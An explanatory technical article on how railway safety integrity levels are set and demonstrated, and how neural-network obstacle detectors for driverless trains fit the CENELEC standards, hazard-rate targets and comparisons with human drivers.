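# Safety integrity levels for railway systems that work with AI components

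## What a safety integrity level is, and where AI meets railway safety systems

A safety integrity level (SIL) is one of four grades, from SIL 1 to SIL 4 (the highest), that set how dependable an electronic safety function must be and how rigorously its makers must develop it. Railways apply the grades to functions whose failure could injure or kill, such as keeping two trains off the same piece of track, braking a train that exceeds its speed limit, or holding the doors shut between stations. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the Copenhagen Metro, the interlocking, which prevents conflicting routes, and the control of train speed are SIL 4, while door management is SIL 3. The European railway standards also have a grade below SIL 1, Basic Integrity, formerly called SIL 0.

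Engineers developed this scheme for relays, circuit boards and software written to a specification. Railways and their suppliers now also want to use learned components, which are software whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from a written specification alone. These are chiefly neural networks that watch the track ahead in place of a driver. They fit the scheme badly, for reasons related to the two kinds of failure a SIL has to cover.

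### Random and systematic failure

A random failure is a hardware failure, such as a relay sticking or a capacitor ageing, that occurs at an unpredictable time but at a rate engineers can estimate. Nobody can tell which relay will fail next, but across enough relays the number of failures per million hours is fairly stable. On 5 October 1993, an automated train on the Nankō Port Town Line in Osaka ran past the end of the line and hit the buffers, injuring 217 people. The presumed cause was a malfunction of relays that passed on the brake command. The line reopened six weeks later with redundant equipment, which is the standard defence against random failures. If one relay in a million fails in a given hour, two independent relays will seldom fail together.

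A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or code, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. On 18 March 2019, two empty trains collided in Hong Kong while the metro operator was testing new signalling software. Government investigators traced the collision to a programming error that made the train protection system malfunction. Simple redundancy does not protect against such errors, because a second computer running the same code fails in the same way at the same time.

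*Railway Applications* (2023), also known as EN 50716, is a software standard from CENELEC, the European standards committee for electrical engineering. Under this standard, every software fault is systematic, while a hardware fault can also be random.

The distinction between random and systematic failures is less sharp than it looks. Short (2019), in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, argues that a hardware component obeys the laws of physics, so anyone who knew its exact condition could predict when it would fail, whereas an undiscovered software bug seems random to the operator. On this view, the two kinds of failure differ in how well engineers can predict them and in the defences available against them.

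### A number and a way of working

A SIL combines both defences. The numerical part is the tolerable hazard rate (THR), the highest rate of a given dangerous failure, per hour and per function, that the railway will accept. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give the bands in the first two columns below, and the third column converts them into years.

| SIL | THR per hour and per function | One dangerous failure of one function in about |
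|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ ≤ THR < 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ ≤ THR < 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ ≤ THR < 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ ≤ THR < 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |

At a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, one function in one installation fails on average once in a billion hours, or roughly 114,000 years. Short cites 12,950 vehicles with onboard units for ERTMS, the European train control system, in service or under contract by 2018. If all of them ran round the clock, each with a single function failing at 10⁻⁹ per hour, the fleet would have such a failure about every nine years. At 10⁻⁸ per hour, it would have roughly one a year.

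The other half of a SIL concerns how people develop and check the software. EN 50716 has tables of techniques for specification, design, coding and testing at each level. The required techniques are the same for SIL 1 and SIL 2, and the same for SIL 3 and SIL 4. From SIL 1 upwards, an assessor from outside the project team must also judge the software. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, the person who validates it may not report to the project manager.

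Software is not given a failure rate because there is no accepted way to calculate the rate of mistakes that nobody has found. CENELEC concedes that no method can prove fairly complex safety software free of faults. The numerical target therefore applies only to random failures. Under EN 50126, the railway standard on risk, which Short quotes, the calculation excludes systematic failures, and the qualitative measures of the SIL have to control them instead. A supplier who shows that a SIL 4 function meets its THR has made a calculation about hardware. For the software, the supplier has shown a disciplined process, and the belief that this discipline keeps unsafe failures down to a similar rate began as expert opinion.

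Short tried to test that opinion against experience. From published figures for onboard ERTMS units and four types of interlocking, he counted 7.1 × 10⁸ equipment hours, with no known accident from an unsafe failure of the equipment. Zero accidents give no usable rate, so he assumed one as a cautious upper bound and got 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour. But the SIL bands concern unsafe failures, most of which cause no accident. In Britain between 1992 and 2001, about one in 500 potentially dangerous cases of a train passing a red signal ended in an accident. By analogy, Short assumed 100 to 1,000 unsafe failures for each accident, which gave 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ unsafe failures per hour, the SIL 2 band. When he added guesses for equipment he could not count, such as axle counters, the estimate fell to about 10⁻⁸, the edge of SIL 4.

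The SIL 2 result reflects limited data more than any observed shortfall, and the better result rests on conjecture, as Short admits. The link between rigour and failure rate is therefore still a judgement even for conventional equipment, though decades of largely reassuring service support it. Learned components have no such record in railway safety functions.

### Which standard governs what

Three European standards from CENELEC each cover part of the work. One is EN 50126, whose first part describes a process for managing reliability, availability, maintainability and safety over the whole life of a system. The second part, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2017), gives methods for assessing risk and deriving SILs from it.

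EN 50129 covers the evidence that an electronic signalling system is fit for acceptance. The supplier presents this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its stated use. An independent assessor examines the safety case. CENELEC published a new edition, *Railway Application* (2026), in May 2026, and the 2018 edition will remain alongside it until 31 May 2029.

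EN 50716 covers software both in signalling and on board trains. It replaces EN 50128, which covered signalling software, and EN 50657, which covered rolling stock software. National standards bodies had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw the older standards, but both numbers still appear in contracts, certificates and research papers. A train's brake controller falls under EN 50126 and EN 50716 but not EN 50129, which is about signalling.

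All three are based on IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems across industries. CENELEC describes the railway set as the sector's equivalent of that series for signalling, so a supplier who complies with the railway standards need not separately show compliance with IEC 61508. The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes worldwide counterparts of the railway standards as IEC 62278, IEC 62279 and IEC 62425. The newest, IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), takes its content from the second part of EN 50126.

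### From the signal to the brakes

Several systems are involved in getting a train from one platform to the next. The first is the interlocking, the trackside system that prevents conflicting routes. Before it lets a train onto a route, it checks that the points are locked in the right position and that no other train occupies the track or has a route across it.

Automatic train protection (ATP) enforces the resulting permission by comparing the train's speed and position with the limits and applying the brakes if the train exceeds its permitted speed or the end of its permitted path. Automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train, accelerating, coasting and braking for the platform. ATP normally supervises it, so an ATO error tends to cause a delay or a missed stopping mark, whereas an ATP error could kill people. The brakes respond to the driver, ATO and ATP. Train builders usually design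 the emergency brake to apply if its control circuit breaks, because a stationary train is safe in most situations.

How much is left for the driver depends on the Grade of Automation (GoA).

| Grade | Driving | Watching the track |
|---|---|---|
| GoA 0 | Driver, on sight, with no automation | Driver |
| GoA 1 | Driver, with ATP as a safeguard against overlooked signals | Driver |
| GoA 2 | ATO starts and stops the train; the driver works the doors and handles emergencies | Driver |
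| GoA 3 | ATO; an attendant on board works the doors and takes over in an emergency | Protected track or sensors |
| GoA 4 | ATO, including the doors; no staff needed on board | Protected track or sensors |

The interlocking and ATP work from the positions of trains and points, so they do not detect a fallen tree, a car stuck on a level crossing or a person on the rails. At the lower grades of automation, the driver watches for them. In Japan, an intermediate arrangement called GoA 2.5 automates the driving but keeps an attendant in the cab, mainly to look for obstacles and make emergency stops.

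Driverless metros have run since the 1980s without any machine learning, because their builders keep people and objects off the track with tunnels, viaducts, fences and platform doors. Objects still sometimes reach the track. On 10 May 2023, a construction crane fell onto the Green line of the Taichung metro in Taiwan while a driverless train was stopped nearby. The train then set off and hit the crane. Attendants had contacted the control centre, but there was not enough time to apply the emergency brakes remotely, which would have taken 20 seconds.

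### Where learned components come in

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper from a French and Canadian research programme to which the French national railway SNCF contributed, sorts safety-critical railway tasks by whether machines or people perform them. Machines handle signalling and speed control, using systems that authorities have certified from end to end and that contain no machine learning. People drive, keep a lookout, and inspect the train before it leaves. The interest in machine learning is mostly in these human tasks. A driverless train on existing track has to read lineside signals, cope with weather and, above all, detect obstacles, because a main line has thousands of kilometres of open track that is seldom practical to fence like a metro.

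CENELEC does not allow SILs for non-electronic functions, so the driver's task of keeping lookout never had one. Training, operating rules and periodic competence checks covered it instead. Once cameras and a neural network take over the task, it becomes an electronic function, and someone has to decide what integrity it needs.

A typical obstacle detector takes camera images, often with distance readings from laser scanners (lidar), and a neural network marks anything that looks like a person, a vehicle or debris on the track. Conventional software turns the result into a request to slow down or stop. That request goes to a SIL-rated system, meaning a conventional system, such as ATP, that has been developed and assessed to a stated SIL. The boundary is the interface where the learned component's output enters the SIL-rated system.

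Railways have been testing such equipment for years; SNCF began running a regional train with sensors and software in March 2021. But Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who all work for the train and signalling manufacturer Alstom, wrote in September 2026 that railways regularly use AI only where safety does not depend on it, for instance to predict when track circuits and point machines will need maintenance. They say the need for trust and a high SIL has so far kept AI out of obstacle detection, for example.

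They also put the usual accuracy of AI models at 80 to 99%, far short of what a SIL demands. Accuracy and hourly rates are different units, but a rough conversion shows the size of the gap. A detector that judges one image per second and errs on 1% of them makes 36 errors an hour. Many would be false alarms, or misses that the next image corrects. Even so, 36 errors per hour is more than a billion times higher than a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour.

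### What "non-deterministic" means

Engineers' common objection that neural networks are non-deterministic applies to training but mostly not to operation. Delseny and colleagues call learning algorithms fundamentally stochastic, in contrast to classical software. A developer usually starts a network from random numbers and presents the examples in shuffled order, so two training runs on the same data produce different networks. But Delseny and colleagues restrict their analysis to learning that ends before the system enters service. From that point the network is a fixed list of numbers that a computer uses to multiply and add pixel values, so the same image normally gives the same answer.

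The same input can still produce different results. Computers round their arithmetic, and on a parallel processor the order of additions can vary between runs, which may change the last digits of a result and occasionally change a borderline decision. Response times can vary too. Delseny and colleagues list both kinds of variation as implementation concerns, and both also occur in systems without learned components. A network that kept learning in service would be a different case, because its answer to the same image could change from one week to the next.

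Repeatability is of limited help because a camera on a moving train almost never delivers the same image twice, and nobody can tell from a specification which images the network will get wrong. Delseny and colleagues use the term specifiability for the extent to which a list of requirements can describe a system correctly and completely. An ATP system is highly specifiable. Its designers can write down at what speed and distance it must brake, a tester can derive tests from that requirement, and a reviewer can trace code back to it. No one has managed to write an equivalent requirement that defines "a person on the track" in terms of pixels and covers someone who is crouching, half hidden behind a mast, or wearing a dark coat at dusk in the snow.

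Instead, the developer supplies examples, and the network approximates a rule that nobody has written down. According to Delseny and colleagues, the approximation can go wrong in three ways. The type of model may be unable to represent the right rule, the examples are only a sample of what the train will meet, and training may settle on a solution that is not the best available even for that sample. A reviewer cannot find these problems by reading the code. Code coverage, the share of a program that tests have exercised, is little help either, because the network performs much the same multiplications whatever the image shows. A network can also misclassify an image that closely resembles one it got right. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe how small, carefully constructed changes to the input, sometimes invisible to people, can cause such errors.

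A frozen network's mistakes are therefore systematic failures. If it misses a pedestrian in an image, it will miss that pedestrian every time it processes the same image, and so will an identical copy installed beside it. The misses will look random to the operator, much as Short says undiscovered bugs do, because they depend on what is in front of the train. Conventional software also has hidden faults, but its reviewers can check it against a requirement, and the SIL techniques rely on that at almost every step.

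Suppose an assessor has accepted an ATP system at SIL 4, and a supplier connects an obstacle detector to it. The SIL is good evidence that the train will brake when a valid request reaches the ATP, but it is no evidence that the detector will send a request when someone is standing on the track. How much does a SIL on the surrounding system establish about the safety of the whole, and what other evidence is needed?

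## Setting the safety target for each function

To judge whether an obstacle detector is safe enough, railway engineers first need a limit on how often it may miss an obstacle. They derive this limit by working backwards from the accident. They define the system, identify its hazards, choose the criteria for accepting each risk, and set a THR for each hazard. They then divide each THR among the functions whose failure could cause that hazard, and look up each function's SIL in the table of bands.

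None of these steps depends on the technology. *safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025), a talk on a German research project of the same name about driverless regional trains, describes safety requirements as the same whether or not AI performs the function. *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (Röhrig, 2025), the project's final report from the assessment company TÜV Rheinland, reaches the same conclusion. EU risk assessment law, EN 50126 and EN 50129 apply unchanged to functions of the whole vehicle, even if some components use machine learning.

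### From hazard to SIL

The system definition has to state what the system does, where it ends, which trains, speeds and lines it is for, and what it protects. Zeller gives the safe.trAIn detector two aims: to protect passengers from heavy obstacles such as trees, rocks, cars and landslides, and to protect people on the track from the train. Failing to detect a landslide could kill many passengers, while failing to detect a pedestrian will usually kill one person, so the two failures need separate analyses.

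To identify hazards, the team asks what could happen if each function failed, acted too late or acted when it should not. This includes false alarms. Rosić, Stamenković and colleagues (2022) warn in *Analysis of the Safety Level of Obstacle Detection in Autonomous Railway Vehicles* that emergency braking can itself derail a train, so treating every object as the worst case is not automatically safe. It would also stop trains for harmless objects such as cardboard boxes, with no staff on board to deal with the consequences.

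The resulting requirements then have to reach the designers, and this step can fail. R2DATO's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026), from a European research programme, derives safety requirements for three ATO modules and lists open points that affect safety. Its safety team did not know whether anyone had planned the work or staff needed to put those requirements into the system specification.

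As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a railway accepts a THR of 10⁻⁷ per hour for hitting an obstacle that the train should have stopped for. The train hits the obstacle if the detector misses it, the stop request gets lost on its way to the ATP, or the brakes do not respond. Any one of these failures is enough, so their rates add up. The team might apportion 9 × 10⁻⁸ to detection, 9 × 10⁻⁹ to the link and 10⁻⁹ to braking. Each share is that function's tolerable functional failure rate and determines its SIL, which is SIL 3 for detection and SIL 4 for the other two.

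If an accident requires two independent functions to fail together, the combined rate is much lower, approximately λ₁ × λ₂ × (t₁ + t₂), where λ is each function's failure rate and t is the time the system takes to detect that function's failure and reach a safe state. Two functions that each fail at 10⁻⁴ per hour, too often even for SIL 1, have a combined rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour if the system deals with each failure within an hour, which is in the SIL 3 band. But the formula assumes that the failures are independent and that the system can detect them. A camera that goes dark can trigger an alarm, but a neural network that fails to detect a pedestrian triggers none, and a second network may miss the same pedestrian.

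### Three ways to accept a risk

In the EU, Implementing Regulation 402/2013 sets a common safety method for assessing the risk of changes to the railway. The full procedure applies to significant changes. The organisation proposing the change decides whether it is significant by considering the worst credible consequence of a failure, how novel and complex the change is, how well the organisation can monitor and reverse it, and the combined effect of earlier small changes.

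In a 2023 paper for the Scientific Railway Signalling Symposium, Braband, Kinas and colleagues classify driverless operation on German main lines as significant. They describe ATO-RISK, a project that the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research commissioned to derive risk criteria for GoA 3 and GoA 4. The project used the regulation's three principles for accepting a risk.

The first principle is to follow a code of practice. The code must be generally recognised in the railway sector, relevant to the hazard, and available to the assessment body. A risk controlled by such a code counts as acceptable without further analysis. For fires on board, ATO-RISK could rely on EN 45545, the European fire protection standard, which already covers automated trains without emergency staff. For people on the track as a train pulls into a platform, it used a specification from Nuremberg's driverless metro.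 This specification leads to SIL 1 and a test object 30 cm across. Trains passing through at speed needed a separate analysis.

ATO-RISK also applied this principle to trespassers and suicides. German law bans unauthorised people from the tracks and gives trains priority at level crossings, and the project treated those laws as codes of practice that sufficiently control the risk. It asked for the best possible detection of these people but did not require an explicit risk analysis. It did require one for children, people with disabilities and anyone who slips down a hillside onto the track.

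This distinction affects the calculation more than the detector, which cannot determine from 300 metres away whether a person is there lawfully. It also leaves out many of the victims. Rosić and colleagues report that moving trains kill more than 600 people a year on European railways, not counting suicides or the 250 to 300 deaths at level crossings. They also report that most of the casualties are at crossings or among people crossing the track without permission.

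The second principle is to compare the system with a reference system that has already been shown to be acceptably safe in use. The reference system must have similar functions and interfaces and work under similar operational and environmental conditions. This suits the way railway staff already think. *Insights from Railway Professionals* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2025) reports interviews with eight British drivers, route designers and safety staff, in which drivers and designers mostly judged safety by past results. The paper also notes that a new system has no past results to judge.

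The third principle, explicit risk estimation, covers hazards that the other two do not. ATO-RISK used a German method that combines categories with numbers, because Germany lacked the data for a fully quantitative analysis. Analysts choose an accident class from typical events, which the method's developers checked against Deutsche Bahn's accident database. The analysts then assess what might still prevent the accident and read a tolerable rate from a matrix.

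The amending Regulation 2015/1136 adds two harmonised design targets for failures of technical systems. If a failure could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, typically one that affects many people and causes multiple deaths, the target is at most 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour. If it could lead directly to a critical accident, typically one that affects very few people and causes at least one death, the target is at most 10⁻⁷. "Directly" means that no further failure has to occur. As with a SIL, the supplier must also control systematic failures through processes that match the target. The targets apply to individual functions, not to a whole railway network.

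For obstacle detection, these definitions suggest a target rate of 10⁻⁷ for missing a pedestrian and 10⁻⁹ for missing a landslide in front of a full passenger train. But a detector that cannot see obstacles does harm only when one is on the track, and the obstacle's presence is not an equipment failure. The analyst therefore has to decide whether the rate counts every hour in which the detector could not have seen an obstacle, or only the obstacles it misses. If it counts only missed obstacles, the target also depends on how often obstacles occur.

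### When a machine takes over the lookout

EN 50716 rules out SILs for processes and other measures (definition 3.1.26), so the driver's lookout has no existing SIL to reuse. The team has to derive one from the risk.

The driver's duty is not a clear specification either. Zeller summarises the German operating rules as requiring the driver to keep harm away from the train, which clearly covers heavy obstacles. Zeller lists detecting people on the track as a further aim, "probably needed for public acceptance" of driverless trains. A supplier who automated only the written duty could therefore leave out something people expect of a driver.

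Researchers have proposed targets from SIL 2 to SIL 4. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) uses a THR of 10⁻⁷ per hour for freight trains and calls it SIL 3, although SIL 3 strictly requires a rate below that figure. The paper takes the value from earlier work by Rangra and colleagues, and justifies it on the grounds that a freight train hitting an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train would. This holds for people on the train, but both kinds of train are equally dangerous to a pedestrian.

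*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) calculates that a redundant camera system could meet the target. The paper limits this finding to speeds of up to 120 km/h because nobody had published reliable failure probabilities for camera systems on faster trains.

Rosić and colleagues propose four criteria instead of a single number:

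- The detector must at least preserve the level of safety that the network has already achieved.
- Its reliability and maintainability must follow EN 50126, with a SIL at least equal to that of other onboard signalling equipment.
- The common safety method must show that the new system is at least as safe overall as the existing one.
- The detector must meet national rules on obstacles as safely as drivers do, or the railway must find other ways to control the risk.

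On a train whose ATP is SIL 4, the second criterion implies SIL 4 for the detector. The criterion is based on an analogy with neighbouring equipment, not on an estimate of risk. It also covers only the "technical aspect" of safety, while the first and last criteria compare how well the system handles obstacles with what drivers achieve today. A detector could in principle satisfy all four criteria if it had SIL 4 electronics and spotted obstacles as well as a driver does, so its SIL 4 label would be a poor measure of how many pedestrians it detects.

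The safe.trAIn project arrived at SIL 2. In *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, the final report of the manufacturer Siemens Mobility, Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß describe how safety experts derived a 1% probability of failure on demand using event trees, which trace what can follow from an initial event. This means the detector may miss one dangerous obstacle in 100. They equate this with SIL 2 and say it matches ATO-RISK. Gleirscher and colleagues, however, cite ATO-RISK in support of SIL 3, which they describe as the strictest level it calls for, with weaker levels possible under certain technical and operational conditions. The two readings are compatible if regional trains meet those conditions.

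Even the more lenient target was hard to meet. Röhrig and Walter (2025) state in the summary sheet to TÜV Rheinland's report that the project's detector performed too poorly in tests for its intended use.

### The driver as a benchmark

Zeller takes the 1% target to mean "overall as good as driver". Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, argue that EU law supports comparing a system with a driver. In their view, a driver can serve as a reference system because the regulation requires similar functions and interfaces, not identical ones, and experts agree that colour cameras are similar enough to human eyes. A system without a similar input would need another reference or one of the other two principles. Braband and colleagues are more cautious, noting that nobody has yet settled when a reference is similar enough.

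The bigger difficulty is that "as good as a driver" can correspond to very different error rates. ATO-RISK estimated how often an average driver fails to deal correctly with a clearly recognisable obstacle. One established German method gave 2 in 1,000. It is designed to err towards high human error rates, which is cautious when a driver serves as a backup but too lenient when a machine has to match the driver. The project therefore halved the figure to 1 in 1,000. A British method that also accounts for perception gave about 3 to 9 in 1,000. For objects that are not immediately recognisable as obstacles, the British method gave error probabilities of up to 1, meaning almost certain failure, and the German method's results differed from the British ones by up to a factor of 100.

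These are expert estimates, not measurements. The German research centre has also had drivers tested in simulators. Tagiew and Balaji describe 711 reactions by 43 qualified drivers, who sounded the horn when they saw an orange or brown cube that appeared about 800 metres ahead. The data include reaction times and distances at various speeds, cube sizes and contrasts. But neither the project report nor the cleaned data include the number of cubes that drivers missed, so the experiment cannot yet be used to set a target for missed obstacles.

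Drivers look much less effective in accident records. Tagiew and Balaji cite an analysis of accidents in an undisclosed European region. It found that drivers can avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and only 12% in all conditions. Long braking distances are much of the reason. In German field experiments, drivers typically detected a person at 240 metres by day and at less than 60 metres by night. A train braking at 0.8 m/s² from 100 km/h needs about 480 metres to stop.

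An attentive driver thus fails to react properly to an obvious obstacle less than 1% of the time, but fails to prevent most of the collisions in the records. A machine that only had to match the driver's collision record would face a very weak target. The target would be fairly strict if the machine had to react as reliably as an attentive driver, though it would still be allowed to see no further than a person can. A usable target has to specify which of the two is required, at what distance a detection still counts, and in what light and weather.

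### One missed obstacle in 1,000

The following example is illustrative. Suppose a train meets a dangerous obstacle once in 10,000 hours of running, and the railway tolerates 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour. The permissible probability of missing an obstacle is the tolerable rate divided by the obstacle rate:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻³

The system may miss one obstacle in 1,000. A fleet of 100 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would meet about 50 obstacles a year and miss one every 20 years. If the system missed one in 100, the fleet would miss one every two years.

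The answer depends entirely on how often obstacles occur:

| One obstacle in | Misses allowed at 10⁻⁷ per hour | Missed obstacles per hour if the system misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 train-hours | 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10,000 train-hours | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 100,000 train-hours | 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 1,000,000 train-hours | 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁸ |

If an obstacle appeared once in ten million hours, the railway would meet the target without any detector. Fenced metros rely on this by keeping obstacles rare. The table also shows that the same detector can seem to deserve different SILs depending on how often obstacles appear. With one obstacle in 10,000 hours, a detector that misses 1% of them is at the lenient edge of the SIL 2 band. The British estimate for a driver facing an obvious obstacle, 3 to 9 misses in 1,000, falls inside that band. With one obstacle in 1,000 hours, the same detector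 would not even reach SIL 1.

The survey of Serbian drivers by Rosić and colleagues allows a rough check on the assumed rate. The 68 drivers had an average of 21.7 years of experience, or about 1,476 years in total. They recalled 53 collisions and 255 near misses with people, and 27 collisions and 54 near misses with objects that endangered the train. The survey doesn't give hours at the controls, but if we assume 1,000 a year for each driver, they had a collision or near miss with a person about once every 4,800 hours and with a dangerous object about once every 18,000 hours.

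The invented figure of 10,000 hours lies between the two. At 10⁻⁷ per hour, a detector could miss about one person in 2,100. If the detection of dangerous objects had to meet the stricter design target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the detector could miss only about one dangerous object in 55,000.

These figures are crude because most drivers gave only approximate frequencies for near misses, and many of the people involved may have stepped aside without the driver doing anything. The result also applies only to lines like those the drivers worked on. Rosić and colleagues preferred official Danish data for frequencies because Denmark records near misses as well as accidents.

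### Per hour or per demand

An hourly target suits functions that work continuously. ATP supervises speed all the time, and an undetected failure can become dangerous at any moment. An obstacle detector also runs all the time, but its ability to find obstacles matters only when one is present. Engineers call each such occasion a demand. Meller and colleagues chose a per-demand target because regional trains rarely meet dangerous obstacles. The railway SIL bands are all hourly, but IEC 61508, the general standard, has a separate table for functions needed no more than once a year. In that table, SIL 2 means failing between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 demands.

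Per-demand targets are practical because a supplier can test against them without knowing how many obstacles a line has. Zeller equates the probability of failure on demand with one minus recall, where recall is the share of real obstacles that the detector finds. The two are equal only if each test case represents one complete encounter with an obstacle and the test set reflects the mix of encounters that trains meet in service. A pedestrian may appear in 100 successive images, so recall per image is not the same as recall per pedestrian. A test set full of adults in daylight would hide poor results with children at dusk.

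A per-demand target does not limit total harm. If trespassing on a line doubles, a detector that misses 1% of people will miss twice as many, though its score will not change. An hourly target accounts for this increase, but only if someone updates the obstacle rate.

Equipment failures add to the misses in either case. Suppose a camera fault that raises no alarm occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and staff test the camera every 24 hours. The fault will last 12 hours on average before a test finds it, so the camera is out of action for about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ of the time. If the allowance is one miss in 1,000, this fault uses up about an eighth of it even if the network makes no errors.

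For obstacle detection, it therefore makes sense to set the tolerable risk per hour and derive the detector's per-demand target from it. The obstacle rate assumed in this calculation becomes a condition of use. A railway that moves the system from a fenced line to one with footpaths and level crossings has to repeat the calculation, even if nothing on the train changes.

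## Showing that a conventional system meets its level

After a railway sets a target for a function, the supplier has to show that the equipment meets it. For an interlocking or an ATP computer, the supplier calculates how often the hardware will fail dangerously, documents how people specified, wrote and checked the software, and puts both into a safety case. If an obstacle detector sends a stop request to an ATP computer, this evidence covers the ATP computer.

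### Hardware that fails safely

EN 50129 describes three kinds of fail-safe hardware. In one, inherent fail-safety, every credible failure of a part leaves the system in a safe state. In the classic track circuit, for example, a current flows along the rails and holds up a relay. A train's wheels divert the current, the relay drops under its own weight, and the signal turns red. A cut wire or a dead battery also makes the relay drop, so these faults stop trains without endangering them.

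Microprocessors can fail dangerously as well as safely, because a faulty memory cell can turn "occupied" into "clear" as easily as the reverse. Composite fail-safety therefore uses two or more independent channels that perform the same calculation, and the system permits a train movement only if enough of them agree. In a two-out-of-two arrangement, any disagreement leads to a safe state, usually a red signal or a brake application. In a two-out-of-three arrangement, a channel that disagrees with the other two is shut down, and trains keep running until staff can replace it. British Rail and two signalling companies chose this arrangement for the Solid State Interlocking, which entered service in 1985.

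Reactive fail-safety uses a single channel and a separate check that detects a fault and forces a safe state before it can do harm. The control system of Paris metro line 14 uses processors that attach an arithmetic code to the values they handle. A hardware error almost always makes the code invalid, and a checker outside the processor then withdraws the train's permission to move.

To estimate a channel's failure rate, suppliers add up the rates of its components. As an illustration, suppose each of two channels fails dangerously at 10⁻⁵ per hour, or once in about 11 years, and the system finds any fault and reacts within an hour. The formula for two independent functions, λ₁ × λ₂ × (t₁ + t₂), then gives:

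10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ × (1 + 1) = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

When one channel fails, the other has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in the hour before the system reacts. The factor of two is there because either channel can fail first. Each channel's failure rate is slightly too high for SIL 1, but the rate at which both fail together is one fifth of the strictest SIL 4 rate.

This result depends heavily on how quickly the system finds a fault:

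| Time to detect a fault | Combined rate per hour | Band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Better than SIL 4 requires |
| 1 day | 4.8 × 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 |
| 1 month | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| 1 year | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |

Comparing the channels' outputs reveals a fault only when the fault changes an output. A fault in a part of memory that the program rarely uses could stay hidden for months, so suppliers add self-tests that check the memory and the processor's instructions at fixed intervals.

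The calculation also assumes that the channels fail independently. If one channel failure in 100 comes from a shared cause, such as a voltage surge or an overheated cabinet, and disables both channels in the same way, the pair fails at 10⁻⁷ per hour, 500 times the calculated rate. Even one shared failure in 10,000 would add 10⁻⁹ per hour, more than everything else in the sum combined. Much of the hardware evidence therefore concerns separation, such as different power supplies and isolated circuits, although separation does not protect against programming errors.

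### Why software gets a process and no rate

Other industries also decline to calculate a failure rate for software. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) quotes the aviation standard DO-178C, which says that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a software error as they can for random hardware failures. It also quotes the US military standard MIL-STD-882E, which says that finding the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best".

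Exhaustive testing of software is impractical. Short gives the example of a small program with about 12 million different paths, because it contains a loop that offers five routes and repeats up to ten times. He compares software with welding, where nobody can test every weld, so builders rely on the procedure and the welder's competence.

Leaving software out of the failure calculation can distort the rest of the analysis. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) describes a system that fails if a physical part fails, or if a piece of software and its mechanical backup both fail. The physical part has a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ and the backup 10⁻². If analysts enter an implausibly low rate for the software, the physical part looks like the weak point. But if they can justify only 10⁻² for the software, the software and its backup fail together at a rate of about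 10⁻⁴, which is ten times the rate of the physical part.

### How EN 50716 organises the work

Developers tend to overlook mistakes that follow from their own assumptions. CENELEC gives this as one reason for separating roles in EN 50716, and pressure from supervisors or commercial interests as another. At every level, including Basic Integrity, the people who specify, design or program the software may not act as its verifier or validator. The verifier checks whether each phase produced what it was supposed to. The validator judges whether the finished software meets its requirements and suits its intended use, and nobody may release it for operation without the validator's authorisation.

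From SIL 1 upwards, the people who designed or wrote a component must not be its official testers. They may still run tests, but the verifier or validator has to decide whether to accept the results and record why. The assessor must be organisationally independent of everyone in the project, but may work for the supplier rather than an outside company.

The supplier works from requirement to design to code. Suppose an interlocking has the requirement that a signal may clear only if all points in the route are locked in the correct position. The supplier must be able to show which part of the design fulfils it, which lines of code implement that part, and which tests check them. This traceability is mandatory at SIL 3 and SIL 4. If the supplier cannot adequately trace a piece of code back to a requirement, it must show that the code does not affect safety. Tracing from requirements to code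 reveals requirements that nobody has implemented.

EN 50716 grades each technique as mandatory, highly recommended, recommended, neutral or not recommended, the last of which applies to AI and machine learning from SIL 1 upwards. A supplier who omits a highly recommended technique has to justify the alternative, unless the supplier uses one of the approved combinations. For software architecture, Table A.3 of the standard approves these:

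| Level | Required together | Plus at least one of |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 3 and 4, with diverse programming | Defensive programming, diverse programming, fully defined interfaces, structured methodology | Error-detecting codes, failure assertions, memorising executed cases, modelling |
| SIL 3 and 4, without diverse programming | Defensive programming, error-detecting codes, fully defined interfaces, structured methodology | Fault detection and diagnosis, failure assertions, memorising executed cases, software error effect analysis, modelling |
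| SIL 1 and 2 | Defensive programming, fully defined interfaces, structured methodology | Any other technique named in this table |

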